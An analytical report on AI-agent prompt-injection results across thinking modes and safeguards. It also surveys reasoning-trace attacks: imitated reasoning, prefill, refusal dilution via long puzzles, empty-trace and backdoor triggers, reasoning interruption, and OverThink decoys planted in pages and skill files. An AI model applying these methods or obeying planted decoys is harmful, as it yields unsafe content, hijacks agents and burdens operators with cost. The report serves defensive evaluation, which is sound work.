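Thinking had no consistent effect when the agent operated a desktop. In this table from the May card, the brackets show how many of the 14 scenarios had at least one successful attack within 200 attempts.

| Computer use | Model alone, thinking on | Model alone, thinking off | With safeguards, thinking on | With safeguards, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% (6) | 14.4% (9) | 6.2% (9) | 6.3% (11) |
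| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% (1) | 0.4% (3) | 0.6% (2) | 0.5% (5) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.1% (7) | 6.2% (9) | 5.1% (8) | 3.8% (9) |
| Mythos Preview | 0.4% (3) | 0.4% (2) | 0.3% (3) | 0.4% (2) |

With thinking on, attacks against Opus 4.8 succeeded in a slightly larger share of attempts but in fewer scenarios. With only 14 scenarios, either difference could be chance. In several rows of the table, attacks succeeded in more scenarios with safeguards than without, which is almost certainly noise. For Opus 4.8 with thinking on, Anthropic traces the increase to one scenario that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.

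Gray Swan's labelling error gives some idea of how noisy this test can be. In July, prompt injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2.25 per cent of attempts with thinking on and 6.04 per cent in the runs labelled "without thinking", which actually had adaptive thinking on. The second rate was nearly three times the first, even though the model could think in both sets of runs. The amount of reasoning may have differed, but a gap of that size on this test is poor evidence about the effect of turning thinking off.

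In an older, widely reported result for computer use, attacks on Opus 4.6 with thinking on succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. These last two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so they measure the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once within 200 attempts. Both are for thinking on only, so they can't be used to tell whether thinking helped.

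### Browsing

Thinking sometimes made browser agents easier to hijack. Figures in brackets are the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The safeguards for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are those of auto mode, which are stronger than the ones the other models had in these tests.

| Browser | Model alone, thinking on | Model alone, thinking off | With safeguards, thinking on | With safeguards, thinking off |
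|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% (76.0%) | 47.3% (76.7%) | 23.6% (46.5%) | 12.5% (30.2%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% (78.3%) | 41.1% (74.2%) | 4.2% (12.4%) | 1.4% (8.5%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (62.8%) | 17.8% (46.5%) | 0.5% (3.9%) | 0% (0%) |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% (14.0%) | 3.7% (10.8%) | 2.4% (6.2%) | 2.5% (3.1%) |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% (8.5%) | 4.3% (11.6%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% (7.0%) | 1.0% (5.4%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

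Without safeguards, only Opus 4.8 had a large gap between modes. Thinking nearly doubled the per-attempt success rate of attacks on it, although in coding, thinking had cut the attack success rate for the same model by more than half. With safeguards, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were also more vulnerable with thinking on. The gaps for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are small enough to be due to chance. Their thinking-off results are probably sound, because the labelling error was in Gray Swan's runs and Anthropic built the browser test itself.

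Anthropic doesn't explain why the effect reverses. Wu and colleagues suggested that longer reasoning helps open models by giving them more chances to apply a clear rule about ignoring injected instructions. That fits the coding results, but the same benefit should apply equally to web pages. The reversal might instead come from how the attacks were developed. If the browser testers mostly practised on models with thinking on, their attacks would tend to work best on those models, and the result would be weak evidence about browsing in general.

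VentureBeat accurately reported the success rates of browser attacks on Opus 4.8: 31.5 per cent with thinking on and no safeguards, 0.5 per cent with thinking on and safeguards added, and zero with safeguards and thinking off. The zero depends on the safeguards, since 17.8 per cent of attempts succeeded with thinking off and no safeguards. The 0.5 per cent came from five scenarios, so its difference from zero might be luck. The testers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then used them on the other models, although VentureBeat described the attacker as adapting in real time.

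The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* highlighted that no attacks succeeded against the model in the 129 scenarios. This result holds with thinking on or off, but only with auto mode on. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with thinking on and 15 with it off. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, as many as about 2 per cent of similar scenarios could be vulnerable, and nobody had designed these attacks to get past auto mode.

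### How much the safeguards matter

In the browser, safeguards made far more difference than the thinking mode. With thinking on, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, whereas turning thinking off cut it by less than half. Against Mythos 5 with thinking on and no safeguards, 29.7 per cent of attempts succeeded, about five times the rate for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but none succeeded with auto mode.

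The advantage is smaller in coding. On a single attempt, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded less often with probes and no thinking (4.1 per cent) than with thinking and no probes (7.0 per cent). Over 200 attempts the order reversed, and the attacker broke 65 per cent of scenarios with probes alone and 57.5 per cent with thinking alone. Using both reduced this to 37.5 per cent. In computer use, the safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 only modestly and had no reliable effect on the number of scenarios broken.

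The quality of the safeguards also matters. Anthropic reported that, in older browser tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time with no safeguards, 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. A developer told only that a product "has safeguards" could not tell whether the 7.6 or the 1.4 per cent rate applied.

More aggressive detection also interrupts more legitimate work, because probes flag more harmless text. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 with safeguards was slightly less robust in coding than Opus 4.7 but struck a better balance between robustness and false alarms. The attack tables contain no harmless tasks, so readers can't use them to check the claim about balance.

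Many developers don't get these safeguards. VentureBeat warned buyers that the 0.5 per cent browser figure applied to Anthropic's own products and that Opus 4.8 came without the safeguards on the API. The columns for the model alone are the relevant ones for those developers, and there the choice of thinking mode can matter a lot.

### Why old attacks make models look safe

A low success rate may mean only that the attacks are out of date. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, even over 200 attempts and without safeguards. By May, the standard version of Shade could no longer find successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger version against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. With thinking off, the stronger version succeeded in all 40 scenarios against Sonnet 4.6 and in 38 against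 Opus 4.8, which is newer than any model used in its training.

In the browser, too, attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate close to zero on Anthropic's previous automated test, so an operator relying on that test would have thought the problem nearly solved. Only the attacks that professional testers wrote for the new environments produced the 31.5 per cent success rate.

Fixed attack sets can also hide differences between thinking modes. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark is a set of attacks on tool-using agents that had worked against several earlier models. On this benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 within 100 attempts in 9.6 per cent of cases with thinking on and 14.4 per cent with it off. In the May coding tests, they succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.5 per cent of cases with thinking on and 95 per cent with it off. The tasks and the number of attempts differ, but both the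 danger of attack and the benefit of thinking looked small on the benchmark. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark.

Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, also uses a fixed set of attacks, which Gray Swan updates. In July, an attacker had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. After Gray Swan added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks, the figure was 4.8 per cent, although the newer test also included fallback. Anthropic notes that models that were attacked in the competitions that supplied the benchmark's attacks usually do worse on it, because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic now excludes those models to make the comparison fairer, but this means the remaining models are tested only on attacks designed for other models.

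The adaptive tests can also overstate the risk. Shade practises on the exact scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker rarely knows how the victim's agent is set up and risks detection with every failure. The scenario figures are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The per-attempt figures may be a better guide to the risk from a planted web page that each victim's agent reads once, but only if the attacker has been able to practise beforehand.

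### Settings without results

Anthropic's tables cover thinking on and off but not the effort levels in between. A week-long public contest on Opus 4.8 and other models used only high effort, and all the Indirect Prompt Injection results are with thinking on. Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 have results only with thinking on, and developers can't turn it off in Fable 5.1. The best evidence on how effort levels affect injections is still Yin and colleagues' test of GPT-5.6 Terra, where higher effort helped only slightly.

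Other companies had disclosed much less by the spring of 2026. VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single score for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. That score was 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 with thinking. Google published no success rate for injections against Gemini 3. Meta reported that its separate defences cut the success rate of attacks on a public benchmark from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent, but this result measures the defences more than any model. None of these figures is broken down by effort level.

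For models with both thinking modes, Anthropic's cards also report only the average across modes when the agent's own user asks it to do something harmful on a computer. Separate results would be especially useful here, because that user may be able to choose the weaker mode. Opus 5 refused 93.75 per cent of 112 such tasks, but the two modes could have done equally well, or one could have refused every task and the other only 87.5 per cent.

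## Attacks that plant, extend or cut short the reasoning

When an attacker changes the thinking mode or effort level, the model still writes its own reasoning. Some attackers interfere with the reasoning trace directly by planting text that the model treats as its own thinking, filling the trace with unrelated work, or making the model answer before it has thought. Any of these could turn a refusal into compliance, but they need very different kinds of access.

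| Attack | Effect on the trace | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation reasoning | Plants reasoning that favours helping | The prompt |
| Prefill | Plants the opening of the trace or answer | The start of the model's output |
| Long harmless task | Fills the trace with unrelated work | The prompt |
| False end of reasoning | Leaves the trace empty | The exact text given to the model, including its special markers |
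| Backdoor | Leaves the trace empty when a trigger appears | The model's training, and later part of its input |
| Reasoning interruption | Stops the trace and leaves no answer | Any text the model reads |

### Imitation reasoning in the prompt

Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *H-CoT* that an attacker can plant reasoning through an ordinary chat window. The commercial models they tested displayed some of their thinking to users at the time. The researchers altered that text and included it in a harmful request, so the model received what looked like its own thinking, already leading toward compliance.

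The test set contained 50 requests for criminal plans, each disguised as teaching material. Without the attack, OpenAI's o1 refused 99 per cent of them in January 2025. Under attack, its refusal rate fell below 2 per cent in some cases. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from about 20 per cent to 4 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking refused fewer than 10 per cent even without the attack, and the attack changed its tone from cautious to eager.

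The attack probably works because it skips the point at which the model would otherwise decide whether to help. If the model starts from reasoning about how to help, it may treat that decision as already made.

The drop from 99 per cent makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it was. Kuo and colleagues used o1's refusals to check that their requests were harmful enough, which ensured a high starting refusal rate. They also found that later updates made o1 refuse less often even without an attack, which may account for part of the drop.

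Providers that hide or summarise the trace make it harder for attackers to obtain the target's reasoning, but attackers can use another model to imitate it. *AutoRAN*, by Liang, Jiang and colleagues, uses a weaker model with less safety training to write the imitation, then adapts the attack to whatever the target's refusals reveal about its reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) retested both attacks on later models, using requests from HarmBench, and found that they still worked. H-CoT succeeded on 60 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 per cent to o4-mini and 66 per cent to Grok 3 Mini, but only 11 per cent to Claude Sonnet 4. AutoRAN succeeded on 47 to 69 per cent of requests to the first three models and 5 per cent to Claude. The o4-mini results show that hiding the reasoning trace was not enough to protect that model. The requests and the judging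 differed from those in the original H-CoT tests, so the figures don't show how much models had improved.

### Prefilled output

An attacker who can write the start of the model's output is in a much stronger position than one who can only write the prompt. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 32 open-weight models, using five sets of harmful requests. They placed the same imitation reasoning either at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's output. A safety model judged each response nine times, and they used the majority verdict.

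With thinking off, the stronger version of the prefill multiplied the average attack success rate by 3.4, adding 41.4 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 17 to 59 per cent. Imitation reasoning in the prompt added only 5.0 points. In the most extreme case, prefill raised the success rate against Seed-OSS-36B from 0.6 to 96.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Special markers separate the user's text from the model's, and safety training teaches the model to judge the text before the boundary. During training, the text after the boundary is the response the model is learning to produce, so the model tends to continue that text rather than judge it. Few models have been trained to refuse when the response already begins by agreeing to help.

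Under the stronger prefill, GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe responses to the AdvBench requests when it could think first, but 35.2 per cent of its responses were unsafe when the researchers made it answer directly. Prefill can therefore reverse the usual ranking of the modes. Without planted text, four hybrid models gave unsafe answers to an average of 10.8 per cent of another set of requests with thinking on and 9.3 per cent with it off. A developer who can't rule out prefill has a reason to keep thinking on, even for a model that normally refuses slightly more often without it.

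The researchers also tried planted openings on commercial models. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | No attack | Planted opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, fill-in-the-middle | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat with prefill | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
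| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |

A fill-in-the-middle interface asks a model to complete a gap in a text, which is useful for writing code. DeepSeek's version gave unsafe responses to 40.6 per cent of requests before anyone planted anything, compared with 1.7 per cent through its chat interface. Safety training that works in a conversation may not carry over to interfaces with a different format.

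Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted prefill and still refused nearly every request, so training can protect a model against at least this version of the attack. GPT-5.2's result is harder to interpret because the researchers sent it the planted text in the message format that Claude uses, and an interface may treat such text as a finished message rather than an opening for the model to continue. GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model, resisted about as well, which suggests that OpenAI's interface explains some of the resistance.

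### Whether interfaces still accept prefill

In *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, Anthropic used to recommend prefill for skipping introductions, enforcing a data format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. In another version of that guide, Anthropic said that prefill worked only with extended thinking off. An attacker using prefill therefore had to choose the non-thinking mode, where Li and colleagues found prefill most effective.

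Newer Claude models no longer accept requests that end with a partial Claude response for the model to continue. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for software that developers use to build agents, lists Claude 4.6 and later as lacking support, and Anthropic returns an error for such requests. The restriction also inconvenienced legitimate developers, including Agno, which had some of its own requests fail. The company now adds a user message at the end so that the model doesn't treat the earlier text as an unfinished reply.

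The underlying weakness remains. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". Fable 5 is the same model, so it should share the weakness. Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue planted text in which it appeared to have started misbehaving unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute saw this in its own tests, but Anthropic judged the behaviour neither fully new nor actively dangerous. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly less resistant to prefill than Sonnet 4.6.

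An ordinary customer shouldn't be able to exploit this in Fable 5, because the interface rejects the request before it reaches the model. The weakness would matter if someone stole the weights or found a way around that check. Developers still supply the earlier turns of a conversation, including those attributed to Claude. Planting misbehaviour in an earlier turn might have a similar but weaker effect, though these sources include no measurements of it.

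In January 2026, Li and colleagues listed Gemini, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen service among those that let callers set the start of a response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can also do this, since a service's restrictions don't apply to them.

### Filling the trace with harmless work

Zhao and colleagues' Chain-of-Thought Hijacking attack needs only a prompt, which places a long, harmless puzzle before the harmful request. The target model may reason about the puzzle for more than five minutes before it reaches the request. Another language model writes the prompt and revises it based on the target's earlier answers.

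On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94 per cent against o4-mini, 100 per cent against Grok 3 Mini and 94 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4. It also succeeded every time against DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. The attacker could revise a prompt after a failure, so a single attempt would probably succeed less often. Even so, none of the three earlier attacks in the comparison had exceeded 22 per cent against Claude.

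Zhao and colleagues call their explanation "refusal dilution". A model gives more attention to some parts of the earlier text than to others as it writes. As harmless reasoning accumulates, the harmful request makes up a smaller share of that text and contributes less to the signal that would trigger a refusal.

To test this, they compared Qwen3-14B's activations on harmful and harmless instructions to find a "refusal direction", a pattern associated with refusing. Removing that pattern raised the attack success rate on ordinary harmful requests from 11 to 91 per cent. Adding it when the model processed harmless requests cut the share it answered from 94 to 1 per cent.

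The strength of the signal for a given prompt is

R = h · v

where h is the model's activations at the last token of the input and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A larger R means a stronger push towards refusing. The researchers kept the puzzle the same and cut the reasoning about it to six different lengths. For harmful requests, R fell as the reasoning grew longer. For harmless requests it barely changed, so the longer text was not simply weakening every signal in the model.

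They also measured where the model's attention went:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle

Both pieces of text stayed the same length, but the ratio fell as the reasoning between them and the answer grew. The researchers then switched off some of the attention heads (the components that distribute attention) where this drop was clearest. This reduced R more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

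This is good evidence that long reasoning weakens the refusal signal in Qwen3-14B, and the researchers saw a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B. It is weaker evidence about why the attack works on commercial models, whose activations they couldn't inspect. The attack also disguises the harmful request as part of the puzzle, so a model might fail to recognise it however long it reasoned. Any long stretch of harmless text might also weaken the signal, even if the model didn't write it as reasoning.

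Refusal may not depend entirely on a single direction in other models either. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, removed refusal directions from four open reasoning models. Compliance with harmful requests rose, but less reliably than after the same change to non-reasoning models, and the four models' general abilities declined noticeably.

Zhao and colleagues' preliminary experiment can also be read another way. The open model s1-32B complied with 27 per cent of harmful requests when they cut its trace to almost nothing, 51 per cent with its normal trace and 80 per cent when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. That reasoning was about the request itself, so there was no puzzle to cause dilution. The model is closely related to s1.1, which tends to reason its way into complying even without an attacker, and a longer trace gives it more opportunity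 to do so. Wu and colleagues found no such decline in safety when they forced other open models to think for longer about harmful requests.

Reasoning effort made little difference to the attack's success rate. On 50 requests to GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 72 per cent of the time at minimal effort, 76 per cent at low and 68 per cent at high. The gap between low and high is four requests, which could easily be chance. A provider therefore can't count on raising or lowering effort to stop the attack.

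Before publishing, the researchers gave their prompts and code to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four acknowledged the report, and several began evaluating defences. The paper includes no tests run after a fix, and the commercial models it covers are now well over a year old, so the attack's success rate on current models is unknown.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A "Think Less" prompt reduces reasoning, but other attacks can remove it entirely. Special markers show a reasoning model where its trace begins and ends. If the text it receives already contains an empty, finished trace, the model may go straight to its answer and get more problems wrong. Wu (2025) calls this an "unthinking" vulnerability in *Unthinking Vulnerability of Large Reasoning Models*. Qwen3's legitimate off switch also leaves the trace block empty, but in the attack it is the attacker, not the developer,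 who turns reasoning off.

Attackers can also make a model skip its reasoning by searching for text that has this effect or by training the model to do it. In *BoT*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used training to add a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger can be an ordinary-looking phrase.

They fine-tuned five open models on 200 examples that contained the trigger and no reasoning, along with about as many normal examples. When the trigger was present, the models skipped their reasoning 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Without it, they still reasoned in at least 96 per cent of cases, so a developer running routine tests would probably notice nothing. In one 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the trigger cut the average output from 1,487 tokens to 18. Telling the models not to think had no effect on four of the five.

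This attacker needs far more access than someone typing into a chat window. They must train the model, either by altering an open-weight model and republishing it or by misusing a provider's fine-tuning service, and then get the trigger into a victim's input. (Other backdoors make a model reason for too long.)

Zhu and colleagues treated the harm as lost accuracy on mathematics and coding, and didn't measure refusals. Suppressing the reasoning probably helps a jailbreak on some models and hinders it on others, just as turning off thinking with the ordinary switch does. In principle, a model that needs its trace to recognize a disguised request should refuse less often without it. GPT-OSS-120B was less safe under prefill when it had to answer directly, but s1-32B was safest when its trace was almost empty.

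*Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (Cui and Zuo, 2025) studies adversarial prompts that halt DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and leave the final answer empty. Attackers can deliver these prompts through prompt injection, so a planted document could deny service by causing an assistant to return nothing to its user.

### Recovering an answer and keeping a refusal

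Models are fairly good at recovering when someone tampers with their reasoning about a problem that has a right answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems, all of which every model could already solve. They took each model's own correct trace, altered it at one of five points and deleted everything after the change. They then had the model continue from that point eight times.

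Some changes to the reasoning trace were harmless, such as a paraphrase. Others inserted noise, such as an unrelated encyclopaedia paragraph, or misleading content, such as a wrong step or an invented fact. In most cases, at least five of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and changes near the start of the trace did more damage than later ones.

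Recovering from noise or misleading text could lengthen a model's reasoning by more than 200 per cent, so an attacker who only wanted to raise costs might succeed even when the answer was right. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning but lowered accuracy. The paraphrases kept the content but dropped many expressions of doubt, such as "wait", which often come just before a model checks its work. Smooth, confident text, which an attacker would normally plant, may therefore be harder to recover from than obvious nonsense.

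Even on mathematics, models don't always recover from altered reasoning. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, altered the results at the end of chains of reasoning, then gave the chains to models. The false results could lead a model to ignore correct steps.

Keeping a refusal after a planted decision to comply is a different task from correcting a planted calculation error. A wrong step in a calculation conflicts with the problem, and the model can find the conflict by redoing the sum. A planted decision to help with fraud may contain no error. To reverse it, the model has to apply a rule from its training even though the text it is continuing leads toward helping. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model for catching its own mistakes, but may give it no practice at withdrawing an offer to help.

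The standard for success also differs. Von Recum and colleagues' main measure counts five correct answers out of eight as recovery, but a model that refused an attacker five times out of eight would still give three unsafe answers.

Timing may be the most important difference. In models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that small differences in the opening sentence of the trace could fully determine whether the model refused. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome. It also helps explain why prefill, which supplies the opening, is so effective. On mathematics problems, however, models usually recovered even from early changes.

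Some evidence points to a later decision. Ri and colleagues describe another 2025 study in which poorly aligned models recognised harmful prompts and kept a strong tendency to refuse through most of the trace, then lost it just before answering. They also leave open whether attacks determine the outcome early or whether longer thinking can resist them.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that models can often reach a safe answer after an unsafe start. On one set of requests, they gave nine models the stronger prefill with thinking on. On average, 26.0 per cent of the traces and 16.6 per cent of the answers were unsafe, and 32.5 per cent of responses were unsafe in at least one of the two. Both were therefore unsafe in about 10 per cent of responses, so roughly three in five unsafe traces led to a safe answer. Some of those traces may have counted as unsafe mainly because of the planted opening.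 An attacker who could read the traces as well as the answers would still have obtained unsafe text about twice as often as one who saw only the answers.

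## Attacks that make a model reason too long

A model that recovers from tampered reasoning may still write several times as many tokens before reaching the right answer. Overthinking attacks are designed to cause this extra output, and someone other than the attacker usually pays for it.

Attacks that make a model do excess work are older than reasoning models. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues used inputs called sponge examples to raise the energy use and delay of real translation services by up to 6,000 times, according to Wang, Cao and colleagues in *Inducing Overthink* (2026). *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) states that reasoning models make the problem considerably larger, because an input can control much more of the work they do.

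### What long reasoning costs, and who pays

The price of a request to a commercial model is

cost = input tokens × input price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, so a thousand reasoning tokens cost $0.05. An application that handles 10,000 requests a day, with 1,000 reasoning tokens each, spends $500 a day on reasoning. If every request used twenty times as many reasoning tokens, the daily cost would be $10,000. A response can contain at most 128,000 output tokens, which cost $6.40.

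OpenAI also charges 1.5 times the normal output rate for the whole request once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, so a full-length response costs $9.60. Planted text that makes an agent gather more material could, in principle, raise both the number of tokens and the price per token.

An attacker rarely reaches every request. If an attack multiplies the reasoning in a share f of requests by k, and all requests would otherwise cost the same, total reasoning rises by a factor of

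1 + f(k − 1)

An attack that multiplies the cost of a request by 20 and reaches 1 per cent of requests raises the total cost by 19 per cent, from $500 to $595 a day. The number of requests an attacker can reach matters as much as the effect on each one.

Who pays for the extra reasoning depends on how the attack arrives. When an agent reads text that an attacker planted, the agent's operator pays. When attackers send costly prompts themselves through a free or flat-fee service, the provider absorbs the cost. Attackers who use a paid API account pay for their own prompts, so they harm others only by adding load to shared hardware. That load can slow down other users in any of these cases, because a long response occupies memory and processing time that their requests need. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines uses more hardware time and electricity.

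### OverThink: a decoy in retrieved material

Kumar, Roh and colleagues first described OverThink, the best-known overthinking attack that uses planted text, in *OVERTHINK* (February 2025) and have since tested it on newer models. The attacker puts a decoy problem in a web page, document or code repository that the victim's model will read. The decoy is unrelated to the user's question, but the surrounding text gives the model a reason to solve it before answering. The user still gets a correct answer. Because providers usually hide the reasoning trace, the user may notice only a longer wait.

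Problems that people find hard don't always make good decoys. Across o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, Sudoku puzzles drew an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, compared with 8,923 for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The researchers suggest that long tasks with many small, checkable steps work best because a model can keep finding mistakes and going back, and that a model is less likely to continue if it can't check its steps. For their main tests they chose Markov decision processes, which are planning problems in which the solver calculates the value of each action in each situation.

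The researchers also automated the search for better decoys. A language model writes variations on the decoys that have worked best so far, and the researchers measure how much reasoning each variation causes. The amount can vary widely between runs of the same decoy, so they average it over several runs.

An attacker can put a general decoy in any page, so it is easy to spread. Tailoring the decoy to the page's subject takes more work but makes it harder to filter out without losing information the user needs.

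Kumar and colleagues tested a general decoy on nine models. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for six of them on 100 questions from FreshQA, which comes with long web pages, and 100 from SQuAD, which comes with short passages.

| Model | FreshQA, before → under attack | SQuAD, before → under attack |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) |
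| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) |
| Mistral's reasoning model | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) |

The 46-fold increase, the largest in the study, mostly reflects how little reasoning SQuAD normally needs. On these two sets and three kinds of multi-step puzzle, the decoy added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning, whatever the question. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, those tokens would cost $0.32 to $0.36 per request. The number of added tokens is a better guide to the damage than the multiplier.

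Accuracy held up well on factual questions. On FreshQA it moved by no more than 5 percentage points in either direction, and on SQuAD only Grok lost more than a point, falling from 100 to 90 per cent. The attack may be easier to notice on multi-step puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80 to 66 per cent, although a drop of that size on about 50 puzzles could be partly chance. The decoy also lengthened reasoning less on the multi-step puzzles, by a factor of 1 to 12 depending on the model and puzzle.

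Tailoring and optimising the decoy made the attack stronger. On 50 FreshQA questions, GPT-5 averaged 15,500 reasoning tokens, 27.7 times its normal amount, with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 used 23.3 times its normal amount, but its accuracy fell from 90 to 80 per cent and the decoy appeared in more of its answers. An attacker may therefore have to make the attack easier to notice to get the largest increases.

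The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's model, because a decoy developed on one model often works on another. Text optimised on o1 made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12.0 times as long, slightly more than text optimised on R1 itself (10.5 times). Text optimised on o1-mini was much less effective on o1, making its reasoning 2.9 times as long, compared with 18.1 times for text optimised on o1 itself.

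Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable, but their evidence is mixed. On FreshQA, GPT-5 wrote 3,610 reasoning tokens under attack and the older o3-mini wrote 2,180, although the two wrote almost the same number without the attack. On SQuAD, o3-mini wrote more under attack, with 4,900 tokens compared with 2,940 for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900 tokens under attack and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,710, but that comparison doesn't account for how much each model normally reasons.

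The attack also worked on coding agents in their standard set-up. The researchers planted decoys in code, README files (which introduce a project) and skill files (which tell an agent how to do a type of task). Decoys in skill files were the most effective, multiplying the amount of reasoning by 4.3 in Codex running GPT-5.4, 2.8 in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 and 12.7 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. All the finished programs still passed their tests.

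For two of these agents, reasoning accounted for the smaller part of the added tokens. Claude Code's reasoning grew by about 400 tokens and its output by about 8,000, partly because the agent wrote extra files to work on the decoy. Codex showed the same pattern, so an operator who measured only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the increase in both agents.

Altering images had a weaker effect. Adding distracting details, such as captions in another language or an unusual art style, made reasoning 1.5 times as long in Claude Sonnet 5, 2.2 times in GPT-5 and 2.7 times in Kimi K2.6. The test used only 15 altered images.

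### Searching for problems that are expensive to answer

An attacker who can send prompts directly can use the prompt itself, rather than a decoy, to pose a problem that makes the model reason too long. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues automated the search for such problems. Their method splits ordinary math problems into premises and a final question, then mixes parts from different problems so that the parts no longer fit together. It keeps the versions that draw the longest responses and the most signs of hesitation, and combines those again. The search needs about 60 queries per model and no access to the model's internals.

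Reasoning models tend to struggle with problems that have no answer. They try one interpretation after another instead of pointing out that information is missing. The table gives the average number of output tokens for the original problems and for those the search found.

| Model | SVAMP (simple word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 202 → 3,589 (18×) | 355 → 8,817 (25×) |
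| Qwen3-Thinking | 634 → 5,447 (9×) | 3,618 → 13,007 (4×) |
| o3 | 239 → 3,346 (14×) | 416 → 1,618 (4×) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 455 → 594 (1.3×) | 2,889 → 12,147 (4×) |

The paper's headline figure of 26.1 times compares the length of DeepSeek-R1's longest response to an attack on MATH with that of its longest response to an original problem. The average length rose by a similar factor, 25, but both figures come from the combination of model and test where the attack worked best. On the simple problems, the attack barely lengthened Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses.

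Much of the increase in output doesn't require an automated search. When other researchers removed a premise from MATH problems by hand, DeepSeek-R1's average output rose from 355 tokens to 4,323. The search roughly doubled that.

The attacker can also run the search on a small open model and send the resulting problems to a larger one. Problems found on Qwen3-14B multiplied the average output length of the four models by 2.3 to 8.1 on SVAMP. These multipliers are uncertain because this comparison and the main test use different baselines. Without an attack, DeepSeek-R1 averages 685 tokens in one and 202 in the other, so the same output under attack could count as a 3.6-fold or a 12-fold increase.

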